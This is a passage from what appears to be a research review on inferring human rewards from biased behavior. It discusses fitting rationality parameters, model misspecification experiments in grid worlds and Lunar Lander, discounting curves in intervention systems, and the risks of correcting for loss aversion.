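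Fitting β helped with short-sightedness and the extremal bias. When people had both, a method with β = 1 had a regret of 0.37, on a scale where 0 is the regret of a system given the true reward and 1 is that of random behavior. Fitting β reduced this to 0.11, close to the 0.05 for a method given both biases exactly.

Estimating β from one task didn't help with optimism, because the best β for an optimistic person varied from one reward to another. For very strong optimism, no combination of β and reward reproduced the person's behavior well. With a discount factor of 0.1, by contrast, the fitted model described people's behavior accurately, but about equally well for every candidate reward, so it couldn't identify the true one.

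Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks an option that is worth 2 less to them than the alternative. With β = 1, the method gives this mistake a probability of 12%, so the true reward remains plausible. With β = 10, the probability is about 2 in a billion, so one such mistake practically rules out the true reward.

That need not contradict Skalse and Abate's proof that a wrong β only rescales the rewards. As *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the method has to allow rewards of the resulting size. Ghosal and colleagues fixed the overall size of the rewards, so their method couldn't account for random-looking choices by shrinking all four colors' values together. It might instead have to infer that the person cared about different colors. Their method also had only five pieces of feedback, whereas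 the proof assumes exact knowledge of how often the person takes each action.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who followed assigned reward functions. Demonstrating a path was hard because the controls were slippery, and fitting β improved what the method learned from demonstrations. Comparing two paths was easy, people made few mistakes, and fitting β made little difference. RLHF mostly uses comparisons, but comparing two long chatbot answers may be much harder than comparing two paths on a grid. A single β for all comparisons can't distinguish a biased label from a sound one, which is why Horter and colleagues give each label its own β.

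### From small grids to a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues tested whether errors grow gradually, as their optimistic theorem predicts. On three small grids, simulated people could head for a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a closer square worth 1, and 30% of their moves went in an unintended direction. The method inferred the goal's value by assuming that people planned well apart from random error. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping into lava, which made the risky goal more attractive to them. Others discounted the future too heavily and preferred the closer square. In both cases, the error in the goal's inferred value grew steadily with the mismatch between the model and the person.

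They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They used the method to estimate the pad's location from the flights of simulated pilots. Some pilots misjudged the power of their engines, and others had only partly learned to fly. Those learners' skill stayed fixed, so the test doesn't cover people who improve while they are being observed.

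To include human mistakes that nobody had programmed, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a simplified version and trained a network to imitate them all. The imitation tended to crash before reaching pads off to the side, because the players hadn't properly allowed for gravity. Hong and colleagues then varied the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the pad's inferred location.

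The result is encouraging, but the test was favorable. The imitation network generated the flights, so one of the assumed models was exactly right, which would never happen with real people. Mixing in more of the correct model also guarantees that each step improves the model, whereas a psychologist who adds loss aversion might make a model less accurate. The method also had to infer only one number. When it must infer rewards at several steps, even a small error in the assumed discount factor can reverse their meaning, as in the detour example.

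### When the wrong discount curve works better

A more accurate model of a bias doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025), an AI system decides when to encourage a person who is working toward a goal, such as doing physical therapy, but might settle for watching television. The simulated people discount hyperbolically. The system is given each person's discount rate, k, and all the rewards, but it usually has to learn how actions change the person's situation.

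Moore and colleagues replaced the correct hyperbolic curve with an exponential one whose discount factor is 1/(1 + k). For k = 1, the two curves compare as follows:

| Steps of delay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic weight | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Exponential weight | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

At longer delays, the exponential curve makes people look more impatient than they are, so the system tends to encourage them too often. Suppose television is available now and worth 0.3, and the goal is two steps away and worth 1. The person values the goal at 0.33 and will pursue it without help, but the system estimates that the person values it at 0.25 and sends a reminder.

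When the system was given information on how actions led from one situation to another, it did as well with the hyperbolic model as with perfect knowledge of the person. It did better with the exponential model when it had to learn this information. The hyperbolic model still predicted people's valuations more accurately, but errors in what the system had learned caused it to miss more occasions when someone needed encouragement if it used that model. Missing an occasion could lower the score much more than sending a reminder, because the system lost 1 point if the person gave up and only 0.1 for each reminder.

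The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curve, though. In the exponential model, Moore and colleagues also assumed that reminders had the greatest possible effect, which alone would make a system send more of them. The hyperbolic model used the true effect. They also left out preference reversals, the main reason to use a hyperbolic curve, and didn't test whether the exponential model would help a system infer what people value.

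### Correcting for loss aversion that isn't there

Only Chan and colleagues simulate loss aversion, the bias in these methods' equations whose size is most disputed. They use a logarithmic curve that flattens large rewards much more than Tversky and Kahneman's does. The only loss in their grid world is falling into a hole, and the method is given the penalty for that in advance. All of the experiments involve moving around grids, small abstract worlds, or simulated vehicles and robots, and none involves comparing pieces of text, as RLHF raters do.

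The simulations also rarely test what happens when a method corrects too much. Tung and colleagues' crowd-navigation study, described earlier, did test this and found that the correction made learning worse when users had no bias.

Extending an earlier calculation gives a sense of the risk. As before, the gain and the loss from each possible change are equally likely to take any value up to the same maximum. A method learns from a person's choices how much each change feels worth to them. It knows the size of either the gain or the loss, uses an assumed loss-aversion coefficient (λ) to work out the other, and recommends the change if the gain is larger. It would then be wrong this often:

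| Person's true λ | Assumed λ | Wrong if the gain is known | Wrong if the loss is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 1 (no correction) | 28% | 28% |
| 2.25 | 1.31 | 21% | 24% |
| 1.31 | 1 (no correction) | 12% | 12% |
| 1.31 | 2.25 | 21% | 47% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 28% | 50% |

For a person with a λ of 2.25, even a correction that is much too weak helps a little. But if the person's λ is 1.31, using Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 is worse than ignoring loss aversion. If the person has no loss aversion and the method is given the losses, it recommends every change, including the harmful ones.

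Correcting for a λ of 2.25 reduces mistakes only if the person's actual λ is above 1.5 when the gain is known, or above about 1.8 when the loss is known. The correction would therefore reduce mistakes in both cases at Brown, Imai and colleagues' average of 1.955, but in neither case at Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's 1.31.
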